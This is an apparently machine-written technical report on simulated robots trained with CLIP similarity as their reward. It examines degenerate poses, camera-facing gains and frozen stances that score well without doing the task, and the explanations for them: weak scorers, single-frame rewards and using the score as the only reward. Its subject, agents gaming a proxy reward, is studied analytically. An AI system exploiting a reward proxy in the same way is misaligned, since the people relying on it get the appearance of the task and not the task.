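# Degenerate Poses and Behaviors in Simulated Agents Rewarded by CLIP Image–Text Similarity

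## How an agent is paid for looking like a sentence

CLIP-based reward is a technique for training simulated robots using a sentence instead of a hand-written scoring formula. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. Usually an engineer writes a formula for that reward, such as points for forward speed and a penalty for falling over. But for a task like sitting in the lotus position, a formula based on joint angles is hard to write and easy to get wrong. With CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021 for matching images with text, the engineer can write a short description of the goal instead. The simulator renders an image of the robot at each moment, and the reward is CLIP's score for how well the image matches the description.

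Simulated humanoids have learned to kneel and do the splits this way. Other agents have settled into odd postures or frozen in positions that score well without doing the task. Some researchers blame these failures on the CLIP models used so far, others on the limits of a single image, and others on the use of the score as the only reward. Little has been published, and much of it describes what could go wrong without measuring how often it did.

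### The reinforcement learning loop

Time in the simulator runs in steps. At each step the environment is in some state, which for a humanoid means the positions and speeds of its body parts. The agent chooses an action (how hard to drive each joint), the simulator works out the next state, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. The rule by which the agent chooses actions is its policy. Training changes the policy so as to raise the return, which Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of the field, write in the standard form:

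$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $R$ is the reward at each step, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward 20 steps away keeps about 36% of its value, and one 60 steps away keeps under 5%.

The training loop optimizes only the return and has no separate measure of the task. If the reward is a poor proxy for kneeling, training will make the agent better at something else.

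### What CLIP measures

CLIP consists of two neural networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into an embedding, a long list of numbers that marks a point in a shared space. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the pair on 400 million images collected from the internet with their accompanying text. They fed the networks batches of $N$ image–text pairs and set them to pick out, from the $N \times N$ possible pairings, the $N$ that really occurred. Training pushes up the cosine of the angle between the embeddings of a true pair and pushes down the cosine for the $N^2 - N$ false ones. For image $i$ the quantity to minimize is

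$$-\log \frac{\exp(c_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(c_{ij}/\tau)}$$

where $c_{ij}$ is the cosine between image $i$ and text $j$, and $\tau$ is a scaling constant that the networks also learn. A matching term runs from each text to all the images. The batches held 32,768 pairs, so every true pairing had to beat tens of thousands of false ones.

CLIP's training loss depends only on differences between cosines, so adding 0.1 to every cosine in a batch leaves it unchanged. Training therefore gives no absolute meaning to a score of 0.28. The competing images in a batch also come from all over the web, so they seldom differ only in the bend of a knee, which is the distinction a robot learning to kneel depends on.

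CLIP similarity here means the cosine between CLIP's image and text embeddings. It can range from −1 to 1, but the useful range for real pictures and captions is narrow. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), a study of how dataset builders use CLIP to discard badly matched pairs, gives cut-offs of 0.3 for the LAION-400M dataset and 0.28 for the English part of its successor. For the DataComp dataset, the threshold that keeps the best-matching 30% of pairs is 0.281 with one CLIP model and 0.243 with a larger one. Scores from different CLIP models therefore cannot be compared directly, and a score is high only relative to a particular model, sentence and kind of picture.

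To turn CLIP similarity into a reward, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used the cosine as it stands:

$$r(s) = \frac{v_{\text{image}}(s) \cdot v_{\text{text}}}{|v_{\text{image}}(s)| \, |v_{\text{text}}|}$$

In this formula, $s$ is the state, $v_{\text{image}}(s)$ is CLIP's embedding of the simulator's rendered image of that state, $v_{\text{text}}$ is CLIP's embedding of the sentence, and the bars denote an embedding's length. Rocamonde and colleagues call the method VLM-RM (vision-language model as reward model). It uses CLIP as released, whereas earlier groups had first fine-tuned CLIP on robot data or had mostly specified the goal with an image.

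This frame-level reward depends on a single rendered image, so it does not account for speed, direction of movement or earlier frames. Two states that look the same from the camera get the same reward, even if the robot is falling in one and at rest in the other. Klissarov and colleagues describe MineCLIP, a CLIP-style reward model for the game Minecraft that instead scores 16 consecutive frames together.

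### One step of training

In Rocamonde and colleagues' kneeling task, the sentence is "a humanoid robot kneeling". The program computes the sentence's embedding once, before training, and stores it.

The current policy then picks an action, and the simulator moves the humanoid to its next state. The program stores this transition (old state, action, new state) in a buffer with the reward left blank. Once enough transitions have accumulated, the program renders the states as images, runs them through CLIP's image network, and computes the cosine similarity between each image embedding and the stored sentence embedding. In the humanoid runs, it scored frames in batches of 3,200, or 32 episodes. It fills in the rewards and moves the transitions to a second buffer. When computing rewards, the program can also apply goal-baseline regularization, which uses a second, neutral sentence to remove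 parts of the image embedding unrelated to the goal.

Soft actor-critic, a standard learning algorithm, samples past transitions from the second buffer. It updates its estimate of how much future reward each action leads to, then shifts the policy towards actions with higher estimates. The cycle repeats with the next action. A humanoid run lasted 10 million steps in episodes of 100 steps, with a discount factor of 0.95.

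The sentence affects this process only through the cosine similarity. Rocamonde and colleagues used CLIP because they had no reward formula, so they could not check the result against one. Instead, one of them watched 100 episodes per task and labeled how much of each episode the robot spent doing the task. For kneeling, both knees had to touch the floor. An episode counted as a success if the robot met the condition for at least half of its steps. They also compared reward functions using the EPIC distance, which takes less computation because it measures how much two reward functions differ without training a policy.

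### High scores without success

The agent trains on the scorer reward, which here is derived from CLIP similarity. Ground-truth success is a separate measure of whether the robot did the task, as judged by human raters or from the simulator's record of positions and contacts. Either can be high while the other is low.

| | Ground-truth success high | Ground-truth success low |
|---|---|---|
| **Scorer reward high** | Task learned: the robot kneels and its frames score well | Degenerate behavior: the robot holds, say, a crouch that scores about as well as a kneel |
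| **Scorer reward low** | Missed success: the robot kneels but its frames score poorly | Learning failure: the robot flails and its frames score poorly |

This report covers degenerate behavior, which is different from learning failure. In a learning failure, the agent never learns to earn the reward, possibly because of the learning algorithm, the simulator or a reward that gives too little guidance. A degenerate agent does learn to earn the reward, but through behavior other than what was intended. A success rate alone doesn't distinguish the two. Rocamonde and colleagues report 0% success for both "arms crossed" and "standing on one leg". To tell which kind of failure each was, we would need to compare the CLIP scores of its frames with those of frames showing a robot that really had its arms crossed or one foot off the floor. They evaluated the saved policy with the highest CLIP reward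 across four runs, but that doesn't settle the question, because the highest reward could still be low.

The right-hand column is not sharply defined, because a robot can pass a crude test of success in a plainly unintended way. For instance, if it keeps its torso at standing height with its limbs splayed, a rule based on the height of its center of mass would record a success, but a human rater might not. This report counts such cases as degenerate. They are a reason to prefer human raters, or at least to check what the simulator's rule measures.

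*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) provides a theory for the upper right cell. It calls two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. It proves that when every randomized policy is allowed, any two reward functions are hackable unless one of them is constant or both rank all policies the same way. By that standard CLIP similarity is almost certainly a hackable substitute for kneeling, as nearly any other scorer would be. The theorem does not establish whether training will arrive at the bad policy, which is the practical question.

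*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking more narrowly, as occurring when a policy optimized for the substitute reward earns less true reward than some base policy, such as ordinary human driving in a traffic simulation. A humanoid that is meant to kneel but goes from random flailing to a high-scoring crouch kneels neither before nor after training. With the untrained agent as the base policy, the crouch would therefore not count as reward hacking, though it is degenerate in the sense used here.

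Failing to reward a success (the lower left cell) appears to harm learning less than rewarding a failure. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) found this in experiments with rewards from models that compare images with instructions.

Three kinds of degenerate behavior recur in the literature, with very different amounts of evidence for each. One is odd postures, which are close to the intended pose and which CLIP similarity does not distinguish from it. The rating rules of Rocamonde and colleagues exclude several of these. Kneeling in the air does not count as kneeling, and hands on the chest do not count as hands on hips. Such specific rules suggest that the rater had seen these poses, but they don't record how many.

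An agent can gain reward from how it appears to the camera. Skalse and colleagues recall a well-known robot that fooled its reward model, which was not CLIP, by placing itself between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), whose method *MVR* rewards agents using videos shot from several angles, observe that frontal views of a running humanoid often score higher because they show more of the body, regardless of how well it runs. Neither case involved a CLIP-trained agent learning to turn towards the camera, though a fixed camera would create an incentive to do so.

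A static configuration is a pose or an arrangement of objects that the agent reaches and then holds because it earns reward in every frame. Luo and colleagues give the example of a robot meant to run. Running requires alternating the legs, but a single-image reward leads the robot to repeatedly strike the one pose that best matches "running". *Dejavu* (2025) describes a similar problem for a robot rewarded for similarity to a target image rather than a sentence. The robot can find a pose that looks right and then vibrate in place, so the method penalizes idling. Rewarding an agent for holding still is correct when the task calls for it, as when a robot is supposed to kneel.

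### Why holding the wrong pose can pay

The example below shows how an agent can learn a wrong pose even when the right one scores higher. The scores are invented but close in size to the dataset cut-offs above. The episode length and discount factor are those of the VLM-RM humanoid runs.

Policy A puts the robot in a wrong pose at once and keeps it there, at 0.28 per step. Policy B spends 60 steps getting to the true goal, through awkward intermediate positions that score 0.24, and then holds the goal at 0.30. Over an episode of 100 steps:

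- A earns 100 × 0.28 = 28.0.
- B earns 60 × 0.24 + 40 × 0.30 = 14.4 + 12.0 = 26.4.

A has a higher return than B, although A never does the task and B does it for 40 steps. B reaches the goal at step 60 with a return 2.4 below A's, then gains only 0.02 per step on A. It would need 120 steps at the goal to catch up, so it would overtake A only after step 180, but the episode ends at step 100. In the terms of Skalse and colleagues, CLIP similarity and the true reward rank these two policies in opposite orders.

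Discounting puts B at a further disadvantage. Over an endless episode with $\gamma = 0.95$, A's return is 0.28 / 0.05 = 5.6. B's is about 4.9, because the goal is 60 steps away and discounting leaves less than 5% of its value. A longer episode no longer helps B. To beat A under this discount, B would have to reach the goal within 7 steps, whereas within 33 steps was enough in the undiscounted 100-step episode.

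Both policies receive a reward of at least 0.24 on every step, whatever they do. If all episodes have the same length, this minimum adds the same amount to each return and does not change the policies' ranking. If an episode can end early, for instance when the robot falls, the minimum rewards the agent for prolonging the episode. Rocamonde and colleagues encountered this problem with CartPole, a simple test in which a cart balances a pole and the episode normally stops when the pole drops. They removed the stopping rule because, with it, any positive reward, however meaningless, would teach the agent to balance the pole. Potential-based shaping targets the same incentive by adding to the task reward only the discounted change in a score from one step to the next.

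The outcome of this example depends on the gap between the two poses' scores. If the wrong pose scored 0.27 and B reached the goal in 40 steps, B would have the higher undiscounted return, 27.6 to 27.0, but still the lower discounted return. If the wrong pose scored 0.31, A would have the higher return at every episode length and discount factor, because the wrong pose would be the highest-scoring one.

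## Three explanations of the failures

Policy A in the example above is rewarded for its wrong pose because three conditions hold at once. CLIP scores the wrong pose almost as high as the right one, the reward for each frame ignores every other frame, and the agent receives no other reward. Researchers disagree about which condition to change, partly because they work on different tasks. Those who blame weak scorers mostly taught a humanoid to hold poses, those who blame scoring one image at a time also wanted it to walk, and those who object to using the score as the only reward mostly train robot arms to move things.

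### Weak scorers

Rocamonde and colleagues trace the failures of VLM-RM to known limits of the CLIP models of 2023, such as poor spatial reasoning and trouble with simulator images that don't look much like photographs. Of the four CLIP models they compared, only the largest taught the humanoid to kneel. They expect later models to overcome most of the remaining limits, which should reduce these failures.

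Three of the eight poses failed completely or in part. Rewording the prompts and tuning the settings brought no major gains, so the researchers suspect the CLIP scorer. A humanoid with its arms crossed or its hands on its hips looks much like one that is just standing, and they conjecture that current CLIP models cannot detect such small differences in posture. If so, a humanoid that merely stands already gets nearly the full reward and gains little by moving its arms. They attribute the failure to stand on one leg to the humanoid's round feet, which may make the pose very hard or even impossible to hold. No scorer could change that, which is hard to reconcile with their general claim that every failure they met comes from the limits of the models.

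In the worked example, with a discount factor of 0.95, a better scorer would have to lower the score of the wrong pose from 0.28 to about 0.24, roughly the score of the awkward intermediate positions. Raising the score of the right pose would not be enough, because B reaches it so late that the pose's score would have to exceed 1.1 for B to overtake A, and a cosine cannot exceed 1. So a larger model helps if it stops scoring near misses too high. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* emphasizes the same kind of error. It proposes that rewards for unfulfilled instructions are more common than missed rewards, and attributes them to approximation errors in cosine similarity, which can place a trajectory close to an instruction that it does not fulfill.

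An online post by the VLM-RM team reports that they were somewhat surprised to find little evidence of reward hacking. Preliminary runs with smaller CLIP models had produced behavior that looked like reward hacking, but it "entirely went away" with bigger models. This is the most direct evidence that the scorer caused the failures, but it is weak. The post does not describe the behavior, so it is unclear which task was involved, what the robot did, or whether its frames scored well. The robot may have held a wrong pose that a better scorer stopped rewarding, or it may have had an ordinary learning failure that looked suspicious.

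The first major open question in the same post is robustness under optimization pressure, meaning how well the scorer holds up as training searches harder for reward. The post asks how reward hacking depends on both the scorer's size and the agent's strength. A bigger scorer that holds up for 10 million training steps may still give too high a reward to some pose that a longer or better search would find.

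Rocamonde and colleagues expect some problems to persist even at larger scale, because a sentence may leave out part of what the engineer wants and a model may generalize badly from it. The risk is greater for tasks that are hard to describe in one sentence. They recommend independently monitoring agents that learn from automated feedback and, for complex tasks, using a model that can discuss the goal with the user. They also suggest scoring videos instead of images for tasks that go beyond reaching a goal state.

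### What one picture leaves out

*Text-Aware Diffusion for Policy Learning* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2024; not the group behind *MVR*) also describes the limit noted above, that a frame-level reward ignores speed and, in some cases, direction. A better scorer would not remove this limit, which applies to the paper's own image-based method, TADPoLe, as well as to CLIP. The paper adds that walking has no goal frame, since no single picture can show that the robot has walked.

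Simple arithmetic supports them. Suppose one stride passes through $k$ frames with scores $s_1, \dots, s_k$. Then

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i \le \max_i s_i$$

so an agent that can freeze in the highest-scoring frame earns at least as much per step as one that keeps walking. The two tie only if every frame of the stride scores the same. A larger CLIP model can change which frame scores highest, but the inequality holds for any frame-level reward. What can save the walker is physics. A robot caught in mid-stride may be unable to balance there, and then it has to keep moving to earn the reward.

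Luo and colleagues also want the reward to ask whether a pose looks natural. A contorted body may match "kneeling" well enough to earn a high CLIP similarity. TADPoLe therefore replaces CLIP with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise from them with a caption as a guide. The program renders a frame and adds random noise $\epsilon_0$ to it. The diffusion model then predicts that noise twice, once with the sentence ($\hat\epsilon_y$) and once without it ($\hat\epsilon$). The reward combines two terms:

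$$r^{\text{align}} = \lVert \hat\epsilon_y - \hat\epsilon \rVert^2, \qquad r^{\text{rec}} = \lVert \hat\epsilon - \epsilon_0 \rVert^2 - \lVert \hat\epsilon_y - \epsilon_0 \rVert^2$$

The alignment term is large when the sentence greatly changes the prediction, which they take as a sign that the frame contains something the sentence describes. The reconstruction term is large when the sentence helps the model recover the true noise. They use it to approximate naturalness because they expect a model trained on internet images to restore a natural-looking frame more accurately. They multiply the alignment term by 2,000 and the reconstruction term by 200, compress each with a logarithm-like function, and add them. Treating the reconstruction term as naturalness is an interpretation, since the term is zero whenever the model restores a frame equally well with and without the sentence, however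 natural the pose.

The complaint about movement applies to any image model, because none can recover speed from a single picture. A lopsided posture is visible in one picture, though, and a better matching model might learn to score it lower. The complaint about naturalness is therefore largely compatible with the view that weak scoring models cause the failures.

For movement, Luo and colleagues switch to a diffusion model that generates video. This model scores sliding windows of up to eight frames, and the reward for an action is the average over every window that contains the resulting frame. Other groups score whole videos. RoboCLIP, described in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023), gives a single reward for an entire attempt, the cosine similarity between the embeddings of its video and the sentence. Scoring video does not always produce movement, though. With a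 CLIP-style video scorer that Luo and colleagues tested, a simulated dog still stayed frozen in one pose.

The TADPoLe paper also reports limits of its own method. For certain prompts, the reward may respond mainly to the noun, so the agent could remain stationary. If an image of a dog already earns most of the reward for a prompt about a dog doing something, the agent has little incentive to do it. The method also samples new noise at every step, so runs with the same prompt can end in different behavior.

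### A score in the wrong role

Others accept that the scores are rough but object to how they are used. Adeniji, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning*, question whether learned reward functions are suitable as a "direct replacement for task rewards". They plotted several models' scores over expert demonstrations and found them noisy, with no smooth rise towards the goal. They concluded that training on such a signal was unlikely to settle on stable solutions.

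Their alternative uses the score only for pretraining. A simulated robot arm practices with many sentences and no task reward. Its reward gives nine-tenths of the weight to a novelty bonus and the rest to the language score. Training on the real task then uses a reward that the simulator computes from its own state. Errors in the score matter less in pretraining because the agent does not have to solve the task yet. Varying the sentences may also keep the agent from exploiting the scorer's quirks on any one sentence.

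The evidence for CLIP itself is limited. Adeniji and colleagues mainly used R3M, a model trained on first-person videos of human activity, and tried CLIP only in a side test. In another test, where the task was picking up a cup, pretraining without the novelty bonus worked about as well with snippets of Shakespeare as with relevant instructions. With the bonus, relevant instructions worked clearly better than Shakespeare. So at least part of the benefit may come from varied practice, regardless of what the sentences mean.

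Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FuRL*, make the most explicit case against relying on the score alone. They call such rewards fuzzy: right about the broad meaning of a scene and unreliable about its details. A larger model would reduce the fuzziness, they argue, but is unlikely to remove it, because nothing ties a general-purpose scorer to the particular task. That contradicts the hope that scale will be enough. They keep the score as a supplement to a success signal:

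$$r_t = r_t^{\text{task}} + \rho \, r_t^{\text{VLM}}$$

Here $r_t^{\text{task}}$ is 1 when the robot succeeds and 0 otherwise, $r_t^{\text{VLM}}$ is the similarity score, and $\rho$ is a weight, which they set to 0.05. At that weight, B's shortfall of 2.4 in the worked example shrinks to 0.12, and a single success reward of 1 outweighs it. With a discount factor of 0.95, the reward is still slightly larger, at 0.046 against a shortfall of 0.038 when both are discounted to the start of the episode.

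The success signal helps only if the agent succeeds at least once. In one of their examples, a robot arm that should open a door moves its gripper to where it would be after opening the door, without touching the handle. The paper describes the arm's reward as the score alone in the text, but as the score plus the success signal in a figure caption. If the caption is right, the success signal had no effect, because an arm that never opens the door never receives it. Fu and colleagues also found that agents could do worse with an unrepaired score added to the success signal than with the success signal alone.

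They therefore correct the score as well as giving it a smaller role. A helper agent trained only on the success signal takes turns controlling the arm, which can free the arm when it gets stuck. Once some attempts succeed, small networks on top of the frozen scorer learn to rank frames from successful attempts above frames from failed ones, and later frames of a successful attempt above earlier ones.

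Many papers use the score as a supplement without arguing that it has to be one. In *MARVL*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) add it to a success signal for robot arms, but they blame the scorer, which they say is sensitive to the camera's viewpoint, tracks progress poorly and often mismatches instructions and scenes. They observe that irrelevant actions can earn small, steady positive scores, which an agent may accumulate instead of making progress. They pass each score through a steep S-shaped function that pushes everything below a threshold towards zero, and they set the threshold from the scores of the first 10,000 steps, when the agent has learned little. In the worked example, such a threshold might remove the 0.24 that every position earns, but it could easily miss the wrong pose at 0.28, because an untrained agent may rarely reach that pose.

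In *Reward-Zero*, Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026) add CLIP similarity to hand-written rewards, but they say it can also substitute for sparse feedback, and they discuss future rewards built entirely from embeddings. Luo and colleagues add a success signal in their robot-arm tasks because earlier work did so.

Citations can make the case for giving CLIP a supporting role look more popular than it is. Fu and colleagues at one point list VLM-RM and *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* among the methods that add CLIP's score to a task reward, but both trained agents without any task reward. Fu and colleagues describe VLM-RM correctly when discussing their experiments.

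### Where the explanations part

The three explanations are partly compatible, since a scorer can be weak, receive too little information, and be used for the wrong task all at once. But they lead to different expectations on five questions.

- Does scale suffice? Rocamonde and colleagues expect larger models to overcome most of the limits they met. Fu and colleagues expect some error to remain at any size, and even a small one matters if training keeps searching for it.
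- Does the camera create the loophole? A fixed viewpoint may hide the very limb that distinguishes two poses, and then even a perfect image model would score them alike. If the limb is visible and the scores still barely differ, the fault lies with the scorer.
- Can single frames reward movement? Luo and colleagues say that they cannot convey speed. A robot might still learn to move if it cannot hold the best-scoring frame, and in that case the single image would be a handicap that the robot's own instability partly makes up for.
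- Does a high score mean that the robot moved the object? A gripper in the right place beside a closed door may look much like success to a weak scorer. A stronger one might notice the door, whereas the simulator can simply check it.
- Does a second signal help? Those who want the score in a supporting role expect a success signal to correct it, provided the agent sometimes succeeds. A naturalness term is also a second signal, but it comes from the same pictures, so it can discourage a contorted pose without establishing that the robot has done the task.

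## Does a larger CLIP model remove the wrong postures?

A larger CLIP model appears to remove the wrong postures for one pose, kneeling, in the humanoid experiments of Rocamonde and colleagues. However, a later group that repeated part of these experiments with the same CLIP model got a less encouraging result.

### Eight poses for one humanoid

The robot was Humanoid-v4, a standard simulated body in the physics simulator MuJoCo. It is usually trained to stand up, with a reward based on the height of its center of mass. Rocamonde and colleagues replaced that reward with CLIP similarity, wrote one sentence for each of eight poses, and trained separate agents for each pose. They used ViT-bigG-14, the largest CLIP model then available to the public. They also recolored the simulator and added a fixed camera.

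The team trained each pose in four runs that differed only in their random seed. Each run lasted 10 million steps, or 100,000 episodes, and the team saved the policy every 128,000 steps. Of the about 310 policies saved per pose, they rated only the one with the highest CLIP reward. The rater sorted 100 of its episodes into five bins, for a pose held during 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 steps. Every sentence describing a pose began with "a humanoid robot", and the table gives the rest.

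| Pose | Rest of the sentence | Rule for the rater | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kneeling | "kneeling" | Both knees on the floor; not losing balance or kneeling in the air | 100% |
| Lotus position | "seated down, meditating in the lotus position" | Knees on the floor and facing outwards, feet facing inwards | 100% |
| Standing up | "standing up" | No falling | 100% |
| Arms raised | "standing up, with both arms raised" | Standing, both arms up | 100% |
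| Splits | "practicing gymnastics, doing the side splits" | Legs stretched out on the floor | 100% |
| Hands on hips | "standing up with hands on hips" | Both hands at the base of the hips, not on the chest | 64% |
| Arms crossed | "standing up, with its arms crossed" | Hands that touch without crossing do not count | 0% |
| One leg | "standing up on one leg" | Only one leg on the floor, without losing balance | 0% |

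The five complete successes are stronger evidence than they may seem. Training pushes the agent towards whatever scores highest, and the team then picked the highest-scoring of about 310 policies. If a wrong pose had scored above kneeling and been easy for the agent to reach, this procedure should have found it, but the top policy knelt in every rated episode. These results come from the best of four runs, though, so they don't show how often a single run would learn the pose.

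The 0% rows are harder to interpret. If another saved "arms crossed" policy did cross its arms, CLIP gave it a lower reward than one that failed, which would be an error in the scorer. But perhaps none of them learned to, in which case CLIP might have rewarded the correct pose properly if an agent had found it.

The hands-on-hips pose lies in between. Even if the researchers are right that CLIP barely distinguishes it from plain standing, the scores must differ somewhat, or the agent would have had no reason to put its hands there in 64 of 100 episodes. A small difference might be enough to teach the agent the pose without making it reliable.

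The rules exclude near misses, such as hands that meet in front of the chest without crossing. These exclusions are only weak evidence of what the agents did, because a careful rater could have written the same rules before seeing the agents' poses.

Rocamonde and colleagues warn that human ratings might mislead, so they posted videos of all eight agents, including the three that failed. The captions give the sentence and the success rate but don't describe what the failed robots did instead.

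The pass mark is also lenient, since a robot that kneels for 60 steps and then topples over passes. Agents did fall, and *VLM RM Specifying Rewards with Natural Language*, the team's online post, reports that the CLIP reward typically drops at the end of an episode when this happens. Starting with short episodes and lengthening them reduced falls, but the team left this out of the final runs to show that the method works with standard algorithms. The paper's definition of success is also slightly inconsistent. The main text counts a pose held for at least half the steps as a success, while an appendix caption counts only values above 50, so whether an episode in the middle bin passes depends on which wording applies.

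### Four sizes of CLIP

To test the effect of size, Rocamonde and colleagues trained kneeling agents with four CLIP models, using two seeds for each.

| CLIP model, smallest to largest | Kneeling success |
|---|---|
| RN50 | 0% |
| ViT-L-14 | 0% |
| ViT-H-14 | 0% |
| ViT-bigG-14 | 100% |

RN50 is one of OpenAI's original models. The other three come from OpenCLIP, an open-source project that trained them on the public LAION-5B dataset. Because RN50 differs from the others in more than size, comparing only the three OpenCLIP models shows the effect of size more clearly.

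This is the best published evidence that a stronger scorer improves behavior, but it compares success rates for only one pose. It would show that a larger model removes wrong postures only if the smaller models had produced them. A 0% success rate is equally consistent with wrong postures and with a robot that flailed for 10 million steps because its reward gave too little guidance. The team didn't repeat the size comparison for the three poses that failed with the largest model.

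The jump from 0% to 100% between neighboring sizes contrasts with the researchers' other measure of scorer quality, which improved smoothly from model to model. They compare the jump to the sudden gains in ability that large language models sometimes show as they grow. Gradual improvement can produce such a jump. Suppose kneeling scores 0.30 under every model, while a crouch that the robot can reach just as easily scores 0.33 under a small model, 0.31 under a medium one and 0.29 under a large one. The crouch's score falls steadily, but the agent's best choice changes only once, from crouching to kneeling, between the medium and the large model. If this is what happened, the next size up could fix other poses just as abruptly, and a slightly different robot, sentence or camera could make the crouch score highest again.

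### What the EPIC distance can miss

The measure that improved smoothly was the EPIC distance between CLIP similarity and human labels. EPIC stands for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, and its value depends on a chosen collection of states:

$$D = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{1 - \rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation between the two rewards, after a correction that removes differences with no effect on the best policy. When the rewards depend only on the state the robot reaches, the correction subtracts each reward's average, which doesn't change the correlation. The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards, and 1 for perfectly negatively correlated ones.

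For kneeling, the researchers set the true reward to 1 in frames that a person labels as kneeling and 0 in all others. They then derive a formula for the correlation:

$$\rho = \sqrt{p(1-p)} \; \frac{m_1 - m_0}{\sigma}$$

In this formula, $p$ is the share of frames that show the goal, $m_1$ is the average CLIP similarity of those frames, $m_0$ is the average for the rest, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of CLIP similarity over all frames. A high correlation means goal frames score well above other frames on average, relative to the overall spread. Rocamonde and colleagues claim that the quality of the best policy under the CLIP reward "depends entirely" on this correlation.

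That is too strong, because an agent looks for the highest score it can reach, and an average can hide one very high score. Take 100 invented states. Fifty show the goal and score 0.30 each, 49 show something else and score 0.20, and one shows a wrong pose that scores 0.35. The average for non-goal states is

$$m_0 = \frac{49 \times 0.20 + 0.35}{50} = 0.203$$

The standard deviation over all 100 states is about 0.0507, so the correlation is

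$$\rho = 0.5 \times \frac{0.30 - 0.203}{0.0507} \approx 0.96$$

and the EPIC distance is about 0.15. Rocamonde and colleagues plot their kneeling distances on a scale that runs from about 0.3 to 0.7, so this invented scorer would look better than any of the four CLIP models. Yet an agent that can reach the 0.35 state and stay there earns the most by doing so, and its success rate is 0%.

A scorer can also look poor on these measures and still lead an agent to do the task. If 10 of the 50 goal states score 0.30 and every other state, goal or not, scores 0.20, the correlation is only 0.33 and the EPIC distance is 0.58. But the highest-scoring states are all goal states, so an agent that finds them does the task.

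The distance also depends on which states go into the collection. In the first example, the wrong pose makes up 1% of the states, as it might in a sample that nobody has searched for loopholes. After training, the agent may spend most of its time in that pose. If 80 of the 100 states show the wrong pose, 10 show the goal and 10 show something else, the scores of the individual states stay the same, but the correlation falls to about −0.22 and the distance rises to 0.78. A scorer can therefore have a low distance before training even though the agent will learn to exploit the reward.

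For the kneeling comparison, a member of the research team labeled frames from all the saved policies of one run, the highest-reward run with the largest CLIP model. This is a reasonable test of the largest model, since a wrong pose that it scored too highly had a good chance of turning up in its own run. It is a weaker test of the smaller models, because the poses they scored too highly appear in these frames only if the largest model's agent happened to pass through them. The smaller models may therefore be worse than their distances suggest.

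The method is also hard to apply to the poses that failed. If no frame in the collection shows crossed arms, the true reward is 0 everywhere, and a correlation with a constant is undefined. Getting the missing frames would require posing the robot by hand or training it another way. The researchers report the humanoid's EPIC distances only for kneeling, and describe the measure as a useful proxy that agrees well with the success of trained agents.

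Their histograms of CLIP scores, also for kneeling, are more relevant to wrong postures. They show that the scores of goal and non-goal frames separate as the model grows. The right-hand end of such a plot matters most, because a few non-goal frames might score above most of the goal frames there. Those few hardly change the average, but an agent would learn to repeat them.

### Adding a neutral sentence

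If the largest model still overpays near misses, changing the formula might help where a bigger model is not available. Goal-baseline regularization was the researchers' attempt at this. For the humanoid, its neutral sentence is simply "a humanoid robot". Let $\mathbf{g}$, $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{s}$ be the embeddings of the goal sentence, the neutral sentence and the image, each scaled to length 1, and let $L$ be the line through $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{g}$. The reward is

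$$R(s) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \alpha \,\mathrm{proj}_L \mathbf{s} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{s} - \mathbf{g} \rVert^2$$

where $\mathrm{proj}_L \mathbf{s}$ is the point on the line closest to the image embedding, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength. At $\alpha = 0$ the formula reduces to the ordinary cosine, because $\lVert \mathbf{s} - \mathbf{g} \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\,\mathbf{s}\cdot\mathbf{g}$ for vectors of length 1.

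At $\alpha = 1$ the reward depends only on how far along the line the image falls, from 0 at the neutral sentence to 1 at the goal sentence. Some algebra gives this position as

$$t = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\mathbf{s}\cdot\mathbf{g} - \mathbf{s}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{2\,(1 - \mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{b})}$$

So at full strength the reward depends on how much better the image matches "a humanoid robot kneeling" than "a humanoid robot". Suppose a kneeling frame has a similarity of 0.30 to the goal sentence and 0.27 to the neutral one, and a standing frame has 0.28 to both. If a change in the background adds 0.03 to both of the standing frame's similarities, its ordinary CLIP reward rises to 0.31, above the kneeling frame's 0.30. Its position on the line doesn't change, because the 0.03 cancels. With a similarity of 0.90 between the two sentences, the kneeling frame is at 0.65 and the standing frame at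 0.50, so kneeling still gets the higher reward.

The reward depends on the image only through its similarity to the two sentences, whatever the value of $\alpha$. If a robot with crossed arms and a robot with its arms at its sides match both sentences equally well, they get the same reward.

The results fit this account fairly well. For kneeling, Rocamonde and colleagues found that regularization improved the EPIC distance for all four model sizes, especially the smaller ones, and that most intermediate values of $\alpha$ did better than 0 or 1. For the three poses that had failed, they trained new agents with $\alpha$ at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. Agents trained at 0.2 did about as well as those trained without regularization, and agents trained at the higher values did worse. They suggest that the method may help small models more than large ones, or that its improvements are too small to show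 up in a trained agent. They did not study this further because human ratings cost too much.

*ARM-FM* (2025), a paper on using large pretrained models to construct rewards, includes a comparison that uses goal-baseline regularization in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds in which a red triangle picks up keys and opens doors. Its baseline sentence described an agent far from the goal with no key and no open door, which is a description of failure instead of a neutral scene. The agent made no progress on any task. This failure to learn is little evidence about postures, but it shows that goal-baseline regularization can fail when the images are unlike the photographs CLIP learned from.

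### The same model with different judges

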